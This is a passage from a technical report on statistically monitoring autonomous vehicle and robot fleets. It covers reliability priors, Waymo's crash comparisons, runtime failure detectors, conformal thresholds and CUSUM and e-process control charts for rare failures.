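For the invented fleet, suppose the operator's prior is 90% confidence that the injury rate is below one in a billion hours. Then 7.5 million injury-free hours are enough for 95% confidence in the one-in-10-million target, which takes 75 days rather than 300. A single 30-day release without an injury raises confidence only from 90% to about 92%. Almost all of that confidence comes from the evidence behind the prior, so a regulator should examine that evidence most closely.

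Under a strong prior, a failure also adds many more miles to the requirement. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles. By their formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary bound rises only from 275 million to 435 million. After a death, the worst-case prior puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the assessor was wrong.

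The method can also carry evidence over to a new release, if the assessor can say how likely it is that the new one is no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues start with 69 million fatality-free miles on the old version:

- If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million.
- If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

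The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has direct 90% confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal.

Evidence from one season also loses much of its value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. Even then, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The software stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

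A conservative prior does not protect against bad data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the logs count failures without recording which kind they were, even a cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. When test outcomes may be correlated and the prior evidence is weak, further failure-free runs can eventually lower a conservative assessor's confidence, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows.

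### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety website it compares its crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The published differences and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
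|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Three serious crashes are few, but enough to show a gap this wide. The upper end of the exact interval for three events is 8.8, which would still be 85% below the human figure. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take billions of miles to detect a much smaller improvement of 20%.

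The results for individual cities are weaker. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. At that rate, there is about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, a count of zero is strong evidence of a lower crash rate.

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's table, about three people would have died over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely show an improvement. Waymo also leaves out freeways, where it has driven little, so the comparison does not cover the kind of driving behind the closed-lane recall.

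There are several reasons to doubt the size of the reduction. Waymo has to report every injury crash, while people fail to report about 32% of theirs to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure using a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and it points to a study of insurance claims in which its cars did almost as well against recent models as against all cars. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. Some of its cars also travel with nobody inside to be hurt, but that can't explain much of the difference, because airbag crashes fell by the same percentage as injury crashes.

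Waymo made this comparison itself, though from crash reports that others can check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the company's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. This supports a large reduction, although IIHS counted milder crashes and had to judge which ones a human driver would have reported.

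The most important limitation for fleet monitoring is that Waymo pools the miles of all its releases. Waymo says that dividing them would leave too little data in each group, which is true for deaths but less so for serious injuries. If one release drove 24 million miles (an invented figure), human drivers would be expected to have about five serious crashes and 0.26 deaths over that distance. A record with no serious crashes would therefore be some evidence that the release was safer than human drivers, while a record with no deaths would be almost none.

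### Hard braking and near misses

Because injuries are so rare, a monitoring team might instead count something more common, such as hard braking or near misses. Suppose that one near miss in 1,000 ends in an injury. Robots that injure someone once in 10 million hours would then have a near miss once every 10,000 hours. A 30-day release of the invented fleet would produce about 300 near misses, enough to measure their rate to within about 11%.

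The injury rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the share that end in injury. Counting near misses therefore works only if that share is the same across the releases, places or drivers being compared. A new release could easily change that share. If a policy brakes earlier and harder for pedestrians, the count of hard braking events may rise while injuries fall. If a policy fails to detect some pedestrians, it won't brake for them, and the count may even fall.

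Checking the assumed share is difficult because injuries are rare, which is also why the injury rate is hard to measure directly. If none of the 300 near misses ends in an injury, the upper bound on the share from the rule of three is one in 100, ten times the assumed value. So even with a good estimate of the near-miss rate, the operator can't rule out an injury rate ten times the target.

Waymo's website has no counts of hard braking or near misses, but its crash figures allow a rough test of the same idea, using injury crashes to estimate the number of serious ones. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 was serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. If the human share holds for Waymo's cars, the chance of a count that low is under 1%. Waymo had fewer serious crashes than predicted this time, but the result shows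 that a share measured on one kind of driver can be wrong by a factor of three for another.

Developers of driverless cars have also long counted disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider forecasts of this number useful for planning tests but reject extrapolating its trend to argue that a car is safe. The number depends on the test drivers as well as the car, since a driver who has come to trust the car may take over less often.

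Surrogate events are more useful when it is obvious how they could lead to harm. Nobody was hurt in the 11 closed-lane incidents that Rivers describes, but with so few incidents, the true chance of an injury in each could still be as high as about one in four. California banned the cars from its freeways without waiting for a better estimate, because people were working in those lanes.

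## Recognising failures in fleet data

Before an operator can chart closed-lane entries or near misses, a person or an automated system has to label each one as a failure. A fleet that does a million tasks a day records far more video than people can watch, so the operator has to rely on partial sources. The errors in these sources can easily be larger than the change the operator is looking for.

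### Where the labels come from

| Source | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Detectors on the robot | Failures that resemble normal work |
| Human takeovers | Failures that nobody was watching |
| Requests for remote help | Failures that set off no alarm on the robot |
| Customer complaints | Failures with no customer present, or that no customer minded |
| Citations | Illegal acts that no officer or camera saw, and dangerous acts that are legal |
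| Crash reports | Failures without a crash, and small crashes that nobody reported |

The Waymo car that drove into a San Antonio creek was empty, so no passenger could complain. Crash reports alone would not have revealed the company's school-bus problem, which had caused no collisions.

Takeovers are also hard to interpret because once a person takes control, nobody can find out what the robot would have done next. In one trial by Yu and colleagues, a robot spent unusually long trying to grasp a mug and their detector raised an alarm, but the robot then hung the mug up correctly. If an operator had stepped in after the alarm, the log would have shown a prevented failure, even though the robot would have succeeded on its own.

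When an operator takes over from a failing robot, the takeover also cuts short the record of the failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), an operator stopped a failing robot arm about two seconds after things went wrong. Only 9 to 14% of the frames from those failed attempts showed the failure itself, compared with 64 to 66% in simulated attempts that ran to the time limit. Stopping the arm early therefore left little evidence for learning what a failure looks like.

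Requests for remote help depend on the robot's own failure detector. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, a robot joins the queue for an operator only when its detector raises an alarm, so help requests can't be used to check how many failures the detector misses. The system can also adjust its alarm threshold after each mistake, although Yu and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in their tests. If the threshold changes while a fleet is operating, a fall in help requests could mean either that the robots have improved or that the detector has become less sensitive.

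### How runtime detectors work

A runtime detector computes a score that should rise when the robot is failing, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure.

Sentinel, which Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, describe, checks whether the robot's successive plans agree:

1. The policy generates a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few, then the policy generates a new sequence, which overlaps with the rest of the old one.
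2. Sentinel samples many possible sequences at both moments and measures how much the two sets differ over the overlap. Comparing single sequences would be misleading, because a good policy may choose at random between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.
3. Sentinel adds up the differences from the start of the task and raises an alarm if the total passes the threshold.

Comparing plans catches erratic behaviour but can miss a robot that consistently plans to put an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is still making progress, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect a stalled task. In simulated tests made up mostly of such consistent failures, comparing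 plans caught 44% of them, and the two checks together caught 93%.

Another approach is to look for unfamiliar situations. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score uses a model that maps observations from those runs to approximately standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared distance between a mapped observation and the centre of that distribution, so unusual observations score higher.

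But an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents FIPER, a method that requires two warning signs at once, novelty and uncertainty. FIPER uses observations from successful runs to train one network to copy the outputs of another network with random, fixed weights. The copy is accurate for familiar observations and poor for new ones, so the gap between the two outputs measures novelty. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans from the same observation and calculates their entropy. The entropy is low if the plans form a few tight clusters, even if the clusters lie far apart, and high if the plans are spread out. FIPER sums each score over the last few steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their own thresholds.

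*SAFE* (2025) detects failures using signals from inside the policy, a vision-language-action model. Just before the model outputs a movement, its last layer produces a long list of numbers. A small additional network, trained on both successful and failed runs, turns this list into a failure score. In simulation, on tasks the network had not been trained on, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

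In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make this method more reliable when conditions change. They put a distracting object in the scene or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again. They used these extra runs, called contrast sets, both to train the score and to set the threshold. Pooling many kinds of changes generally worked worse than using only distracting objects and rewordings.

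The newest of these detectors is MIND, by Ahmed and colleagues. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's internal activity as several thousand separate features, of which only a few dozen are on at a time. Ahmed and colleagues name a feature, for example "gripper closing next", only if the name is right at least 90% of the time, and they recheck the names on new runs. MIND tracks how long each named feature stays on and how often it switches, and raises an alarm when the resulting score stays high for three frames in a row. The names are mainly useful for explaining a failure, since in simulation a detector that used the raw activity separated failures from successes almost as well as MIND.

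### From the simulator to the physical robot

In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, with a maximum of 1.

| Detector | In simulation | On a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (Agia and colleagues) | Closing a box: 100% of failures caught, 13% false alarms | Pushing a chair: 10 of 10 failures, 1 false alarm in 10 successes |
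| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | 76% balanced accuracy, tested on 2,000 runs | Folding a towel and cleaning up a spill: 74%, tested on 50 runs |
| FIPER (Römer and colleagues) | Three tasks: 66 to 73% balanced accuracy | Folding a rope: 85%. Pushing a chair: 96% |
| SAFECAST (Rajaprakash and colleagues), with the π0 policy | F1 of 0.75, against 0.71 for SAFE | F1 of 0.54, against 0.41 for SAFE |
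| MIND (Ahmed and colleagues), with the π0.5 policy | 99% of 77 failures, 3% false alarms in 88 successes | Pot and lid: 8 of 11 failures. Stacking cups: 8 of 14. One false alarm in 8 successes on each task |

The physical tests are very small. The Sentinel test had one false alarm in ten successes, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Some of the results also overstate performance, because the FAIL-Detect averages use whichever score worked best in each setting, and Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's window length and threshold type because they performed well on these same five tasks.

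MIND's results fell most clearly. The table shows the best of several versions, and the main version's results on the robot could be explained by chance. To check whether the problem was too few robot attempts, Ahmed and colleagues cut their simulated data down to the same numbers. Detection stayed good, which suggests that the problem was the short records of each failure.

On the physical robot running π0, SAFECAST did worse than a rule that always predicts failure, which scored 0.73. That score implies that about 58% of the test runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, SAFECAST beat the rule by 0.81 to 0.77.

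Failure detection depends heavily on familiar conditions. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds with the usual towels, then tested the scores with one towel crumpled and a spatula left beside it, and another towel replaced by a green one. Most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, successful or not. However, even the robot's successes with the unfamiliar towels were often slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Raising the camera by 10 cm in simulation reduced accuracy much less.

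Independent retests are rare. Yu and colleagues tested scores from Sentinel and FAIL-Detect on their own four physical tasks. The FAIL-Detect score wrongly flagged most successes, and their own detector was over 20% more accurate than Sentinel's comparison of plans. Their detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95%, but its performance varied by task. In a separate comparison, it caught 98% of failures with 9% false alarms when the robot poured marbles, and 78% of failures with 18% false alarms when it hung up a mug. Even perfect results on the other two tasks would bring the average accuracy in that comparison to only about 94%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different trials.

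In all of these tests, a failure means the robot did not complete its task. A robot that brushes against a person and then folds the towel counts as a success. Similarly, a robotaxi can pass a school bus illegally and still deliver its passenger. An operator that wants to detect such events has to define them separately and train or test a detector on them.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

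Most of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the operator records the highest score in each of n successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 runs. The chance that it comes first, and so causes a false alarm, is

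1 / (n + 1)

With ten calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed is 9%, and guaranteeing 1% takes 99 runs. An operator who accepts more false alarms can set the threshold lower in the ranking, which should catch more failures. Agia and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms in the chair test, but their ten calibration runs were too few to guarantee it. The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. With ten runs, one set in twenty gives a true false-alarm rate above 26%.

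The guarantee does not limit missed failures, since a detector that never raises an alarm meets it. It also does not limit the share of alarms that are false. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence" 1 − α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. This is easy to misread as the probability that an alarm is real. If α is 1%, at most 1% of successful runs set off an alarm, but close to 100% of alarms could still be false.

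The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. Römer and colleagues tested two thresholds that carry the guarantee, aiming for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, and got averages of 13% and 16%. Their tests included altered objects and starting positions. They had also used the same runs to train the novelty score and to set the thresholds, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee. FIPER's best-known result, catching 92% of failures, comes from a third threshold that has no guarantee and also flagged 35% of successful runs.

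A new release can also invalidate the guarantee, because the new policy generates different plans and internal activity. The operator then has to collect successful runs of the new policy and set the threshold again. The contrast sets of Rajaprakash and colleagues may reduce the damage from changed conditions, but they do not restore the guarantee.

### Nine real alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a fleet does a million tasks a day and fails at ten of them. Its detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of successes, a tenth of Sentinel's false-alarm rate in the chair test. (The numbers here and in the rest of this section are invented.) On an average day, the detector produces

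| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Successes | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

In a fleet where successes outnumber failures by 100,000 to one, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. The same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms in a laboratory test where half the runs fail, because failures are much more common there.

A chart of raw alarms would be nearly useless for detecting a change in the failure rate. If the failure rate doubled, the daily count would rise by nine, but the count already varies by about 100 by chance. Even with a perfectly known baseline, it would take about three years of daily counts for the increase to reach three standard errors. If dusty lenses raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to just 1.01%, the count would rise by 100 a day.

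Stopping the robot at every alarm would also take a lot of operator time. If each alarm took an operator three minutes, the fleet would need 500 hours of operator time a day, nearly all of it for robots that were working normally.

Half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about nine in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 330,000 successful runs without a false alarm.

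### Reviewing the alarms

The usual remedy for a low base rate is a second check. Suppose a slower video model reviews each alarm, and it too catches 90% of real failures but wrongly passes on 1% of the false alarms. About 108 alarms a day remain, eight of them real. At three minutes each, people can review them in about five and a half hours. If the failure rate doubled, confirmed failures would now rise from about eight a day to sixteen, nearly three standard deviations above normal on the first day.

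This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If a long pause causes both to err, the second will clear fewer false alarms. If it clears 90% instead of 99%, about 1,000 alarms remain and the reviewers need 50 hours a day. It therefore helps to base the second check on different evidence, such as a scale reading that shows whether the parcel arrived in the bin.

The second check can also wait until the task is over. Runtime detectors must warn early enough for someone to intervene, and Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's settings partly for speed. Accuracy matters more than speed when counting failures, so the result can arrive the next morning. An operator could use a high threshold for stopping robots and a lower one for saving recordings to review.

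### Auditing what the detectors miss

Reviewing alarms does not reveal failures that never caused one. Checking a random sample of the other tasks can find these failures, but it works badly when they are so rare. In the example, an operator who audited 1,000 unflagged tasks a day would find a missed failure about once every 990 days. After a month without finding any, the operator could conclude only that the detector misses fewer than about 100 failures a day, which is ten times the number of failures that actually occur.

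Reviewers' time is better spent sampling more heavily where failures are likely. The second check clears about 9,900 alarms a day, of which 0.9 on average is a real failure. A cleared alarm is therefore 90 times as likely to be a real failure as an unflagged task. Tasks with scores just below the threshold are also promising to sample. If the operator records how heavily it sampled each group, it can weight the results to estimate the total number of failures across the fleet.

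Complaints, citations and crash reports provide another check on the detector, because they reach the operator whether or not it raised an alarm. Suppose they lead to 40 confirmed failures in a few months, and the detector had flagged 30 of these. The estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 87%. This estimate applies only to the kinds of failure that outsiders notice. The rate might be much lower for other failures, such as crushing the contents of sealed boxes.

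### Correcting the count

If the error rates are known, the operator can correct for them. Let N be the number of tasks, A the number of alarms, s the share of failures that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate. The estimated number of failures is

F = (A − fN) / (s − f)

For the average day in the example, this gives (10,009 − 10,000) / 0.89, or about ten failures, which is correct. But the chance variation of 100 alarms a day becomes an error of about 112 failures. And if the true false-alarm rate is 1.01% while the operator still uses 1%, the formula gives about 122 failures on a day with ten. The formula is mathematically sound, but it subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, so a tiny percentage error in either causes a large percentage error in the result.

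The correction works much better after review. If people remove all the remaining false alarms, the operator only has to divide the number of confirmed failures by the share of real failures that pass both checks, which is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In a 30-day month, 243 confirmed failures would give an estimate of 300, with a standard error of about 19 from chance alone. If the true share were 70%, the estimate should have been 347, so the operator should also report the uncertainty in this share.

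The detection rate may also change with each release, especially for detectors like SAFE and MIND that use the policy's internal activity. Suppose a new release fails as often as the old one, but the share of its failures that both checks catch falls from 81% to 60%. Confirmed failures would drop from about eight a day to six, and the release would seem to have cut failures by a quarter. To compare the two releases fairly, the operator could have the same reviewers judge a sample of tasks from each, using the same written definition of failure and without knowing which release they are watching.

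## Control charts for rare failures

Once reviewers have confirmed the failures in a fleet's records, the operator has a count for each week. A control chart is a rule for deciding which variations in that count are worth investigating. The main example here is again the fleet that averages 0.5 failures a week, whose operator now wants to know quickly if the average rises to 1.5. (These numbers, and those of the other example fleets in this section, are invented.)

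### Ordinary variation and special causes

*Statistical Process Control* (Mohammed, 2024) explains Shewhart's central idea with handwriting. Mohammed wrote the letter "a" seven times with the same hand and pen, and no two came out alike. Comparing the neater ones with the others would teach nothing, because the same process produced them all. Making the letters more uniform requires changing the process, for example by typing. Mohammed wrote an eighth "a" with the other hand, and it looked obviously different. That difference had a special cause, a source of variation from outside the ordinary process.

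In the example fleet, chance alone occasionally produces a week with two or more failures. If engineers look for a specific cause each time and patch whatever they find, they waste effort and risk introducing new failures. Ordinary variation calls for a general improvement, such as better training data, while investigation is the right response to a special cause, such as a bad release or a batch of scratched lenses.

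The chart compares the fleet only with its own past, so it can't show whether the usual failure rate is acceptable. If a policy has driven into floods at the same rate since its first day, the chart will not give an alarm, however dangerous the behaviour is.

To set up a chart, the operator first needs a baseline for the failure rate. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, divide the work into four phases:

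- **Phase 0:** decide what to count, and check that the measurements are sound.
- **Phase I:** study past data, remove points with an identified special cause, and estimate the baseline.
- **Phase II:** compare new data with the baseline.
- **Phase III:** check regularly whether the baseline still fits.

Most research concerns Phase II, but in their view people learn most about a process in Phase I. They also warn that removing valid points just because they look unusual would bias the baseline.

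Mohammed says a chart typically needs 20 to 25 points. For the example fleet, 24 weeks would produce only about 12 failures, and the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0.26 to 0.87 a week. If the operator deploys a new release every 30 days, those weeks span five or six releases. The baseline then describes recent releases as a group, which is enough to judge whether the newest is worse than its predecessors. But if the operator keeps updating the baseline, slow deterioration can become part of it without causing an alarm.

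### Why the usual count chart misleads

Shewhart's charts usually have limits three standard deviations above and below the baseline average. If measurements follow a normal distribution, each point from a stable process has a 0.135% chance of exceeding the upper limit, which is once in 741 points on average. A chart's run length is the number of observations until it gives an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length while the process is stable and a short one after the process changes.

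Setting control limits at three standard deviations is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, Shewhart first justified this choice with a theorem that holds for any distribution. But the theorem guarantees only that at most about 11% of points will fall outside the limits, which would allow a false alarm every nine points.

Rare failures are far from normally distributed. A Poisson count with a mean of 0.5 has a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71, so the upper limit is

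0.5 + 3 × 0.71 = 2.6

Three failures in a week trigger an alarm. If the fleet steadily averages 0.5 failures a week, the probability of three or more in a given week is 1.4%, so the chart gives a false alarm about every 70 weeks instead of the nominal 741. The lower limit is below zero, so the chart can never signal that the fleet has improved.

The operator could instead set the alarm at four failures in a week. False alarms would then come once in 571 weeks on average, but the average time to detect a tripled failure rate would rise from 5 weeks to 15. Because counts are whole numbers, there is no intermediate threshold. Counting failures by quarter would bring the distribution closer to normal, but a bad release could then run for three months before anyone looked at the total.

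### Charting the operation between failures

A weekly count also doesn't show when in the week the failures happened. An alternative is to record the number of operating hours, miles or tasks between consecutive failures. If failures follow the Poisson model, these gaps have an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and a few are very long.

In an example from Quality Digest, a chart based on the time between spills gives an alarm, while a chart of spill counts does not. The first chart converts the time between spills into a yearly rate for each spill. These rates average 1.77 a year, and the latest is above the upper limit of 2.89. The limit is very uncertain, though, because the baseline has only seven rates.

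A single short gap between failures is weak evidence of a higher failure rate, because two failures can easily fall close together by chance. An operator who judged each gap separately could keep false alarms in the example fleet to one in 500 weeks only by limiting alarms to failures within about 81 minutes of each other. If the failure rate tripled, the operator would then wait more than a year on average for an alarm.

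It is much better to add up the evidence from several gaps. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, studies a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, for this purpose. After each failure, the analyst updates a score C:

C = max(0, previous C + k − latest gap)

A gap shorter than the reference value k raises the score, and a longer one lowers it. The chart gives an alarm when the score passes a threshold h. Bourke's table for detecting a tripled rate includes a design with k = 0.591 and h = 2.271, both in units of the average gap. In the example fleet the average gap is two weeks, so k is 1.18 weeks and h is 4.54 weeks. A false alarm occurs on average once every 200 failures, or 400 weeks. After the rate triples, the alarm takes an average of 9.3 failures, or 6.2 weeks.

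These figures depend on the gaps between failures following an exponential distribution. Bourke also tested gaps from a Weibull distribution, which can be either more or less regular than exponential gaps. When the gaps were moderately less regular, a chart designed to give one false alarm per 100 failures gave one per 38. Failures that cluster, for example around the same roadworks, would also cause more false alarms.

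When exposure comes in separate tasks, the operator can count the successful tasks between failures. Bourke's exponential tables also work for these counts, provided that the baseline failure rate is no more than about 0.5% of tasks. The rate of serious failures should be well below that. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommends a closely related chart for monitoring birth defects, with each birth treated as a separate trial.

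### The Poisson CUSUM

Many operators will have only weekly totals, for example because reviewers confirm failures in batches. For these, the score is

S = max(0, S + X − k)

where the S on the right is last week's score and X is this week's number of failures. The best reference value for detecting a rise from r0 to r1 is

k = (r1 − r0) / (ln r1 − ln r0)

This formula comes from comparing how well the two rates explain the data. Under the Poisson model, a week with X failures adds X ln(r1/r0) − (r1 − r0) to the log odds in favour of the higher rate. Dividing by ln(r1/r0) gives X − k. For r0 = 0.5 and r1 = 1.5, k is 1/ln 3, or 0.91.

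The zero in the formula keeps the score from becoming negative during a run of good results. Woodall's *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* describes charts without this floor, on which a hospital can build up "credit" that delays an alarm when its results get worse. A robot fleet's chart should include the floor so that safe weeks don't build up the same credit.

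Knoth's *Compute the CUSUM k and h for given in-control ARL L0*, which documents a statistics program, gives a design close to the example. The design has a baseline of 0.52 failures per period, a shifted rate of 1.56, k = 0.948 and a threshold of 3.832. Its average run length is 500 periods at the baseline and 7 after the shift. The same threshold, rounded to 3.83, should perform about as well for the example fleet.

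Suppose a new release goes out at the start of week 7.

| Week | Failures X | X − 0.91 | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.91 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 2 | 1.09 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 2.54 |
| 11 | 2 | 1.09 | 3.63 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.09 | 4.72, alarm |

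No week reaches three failures, so the ordinary count chart never signals. The CUSUM signals in week 12 because the fleet had ten failures in six weeks, when the expected number was three.

The four charts compare as follows:

| Rule for an alarm | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures in a week | 70 | 5 |
| Four failures in a week | 571 | 15 |
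| CUSUM of gaps (Bourke) | 400 | 6 |
| Poisson CUSUM (Knoth's design) | about 500 | about 7 |

The last two rows use slightly different assumptions about the score when the rate rises, so the small difference between them means little. Both methods are clearly better than the weekly count charts at detecting this kind of change. A Shewhart chart works well for a sudden large jump, such as six failures in one day, and Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend using one alongside a CUSUM.

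The operator also has to choose r1. A CUSUM is most efficient for one size of increase, which should be the smallest that matters in practice. Choosing a very small increase to be safe makes the chart slower to respond to large ones.

A chart's published run length assumes that the baseline failure rate is accurate. If the operator estimated 0.5 failures a week from 24 weeks of data but the true rate was 0.87, the top of the confidence interval, the chart would give a false alarm in less than a year on average instead of almost ten years. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that getting close to the published run lengths generally takes an impractically large baseline sample.

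An operator who wants to detect problems sooner after a new release can start the score at half the threshold instead of zero. A release that is bad from the first day then needs less new evidence to trigger the alarm, but false alarms also tend to come sooner. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Poisson CUSUM control charts* quotes a design for a baseline of 0.25 failures per period in which this head start shortens the average time to a false alarm from 438 periods to 333.

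### When the robots do more work, or harder work

If the fleet doubles in size, its baseline rises from 0.5 failures a week to 1.0. If k stays at 0.91, the score will rise by an average of at least 0.09 a week and soon pass the threshold. To look for a tripled rate again, the operator has to double k to 1.82. A chart of the gaps between failures avoids this problem if it measures them in miles or tasks instead of weeks.

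In *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts*, Rogerson and Yamada monitor clinic visits for lower respiratory infections in Boston. The baseline changes every day, with visits peaking in December and dropping at weekends, so they calculate a separate k for each day from the expected number of visits. They also weight each day's excess, because the threshold that gives the desired run length depends on the expected count. In *Early Detection of a Change in Poisson Rate*, Mei, Han and Tsui (2011) compared other ways to allow for a changing population. In their simulations, a theoretically attractive family of methods was sometimes less efficient than simpler ones.

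Ignoring a changing baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* set a target of 400 observations, on average, between false alarms. With seasonal data, three unadjusted charts averaged only 100 to 197, while the adjusted ones averaged 401 to 404.

The difficulty of the work can change too. Hospitals face this problem because, as Woodall points out, a heart-surgery patient's chance of survival depends on age and health. A risk-adjusted chart therefore uses a statistical model to predict each patient's risk of death, and compares the actual number of deaths with the sum of these predictions. Researchers have also used control charts for industrial and transport accidents, and *Dynamic Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Time Between Events* (2025) applies risk adjustment to pipeline accidents.

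For a delivery robot, the unit might be a street crossing. Suppose the fleet makes 50,000 crossings a week and fails at 5 in a million when it is dry and 30 in a million when it is wet. If a fifth of the crossings are wet, the expected number of failures is

40,000 × 0.000005 + 10,000 × 0.00003 = 0.5

In a rainy week when four-fifths of the crossings are wet, the expected number of failures is 1.25. Two failures that week would not be unusual, and the reference value should rise to 2.28, which is 2.5 times its usual level.

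Risk adjustment can also hide a real problem. An operator should adjust for the weather, but not for anything the policy influences. If a new release enters roadworks more often, and the operator adjusts for roadworks entered, the extra failures will look normal. Even a sensible adjustment for rain builds the fleet's existing weakness in rain into the baseline, so someone still has to decide whether 30 failures in a million wet crossings is acceptable.

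### Tests that remain valid under continuous checking

After a release, engineers will probably look at the failure count every day. An ordinary 5% significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if they look once, at a time fixed in advance. If they keep testing as data arrive and stop when the result is significant, the chance is much higher. Woodall makes the same criticism of hospitals that restart a sequential test each time it ends, because they are certain to get a false alarm eventually and the error rates of a single test no longer mean much.

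An e-process is a running measure of evidence that can be checked continuously. It works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the release is no worse than the baseline. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected fortune is never more than 1, whatever the stopping rule. The probability that the fortune ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

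For weekly counts, the fortune changes by a factor L, the probability of the week's count at the higher rate divided by its probability at the baseline:

L = e^(−(r1 − r0)) × (r1/r0)^X

In the example, L is 3^X/e. A week with no failures multiplies the fortune by 0.37, a week with one failure by 1.10, and a week with two by 3.31. If the calculation starts with the release in week 7 of the series above, the fortune is 13.4 after week 10 and 44 after week 11. The operator can then conclude, at the 5% level, that the release is worse than the baseline, even without having planned to check in week 11. Late reports are still a problem because an incomplete count makes L too small.

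An e-process suits a release because the operator knows when the change would have begun. Dust on a sensor or a new traffic layout can start to cause failures at any time. For a change at an unknown date, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, in effect start a new e-process every week and add up their values. The sum, M, is an e-detector, and the analyst can update it in one step:

M = L × (previous M + 1)

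The added 1 is the stake for the new week. In the example series, starting from zero in week 1, M is 211.5 after week 11. Two failures in week 12 give

M = 3.31 × (211.5 + 1) ≈ 704

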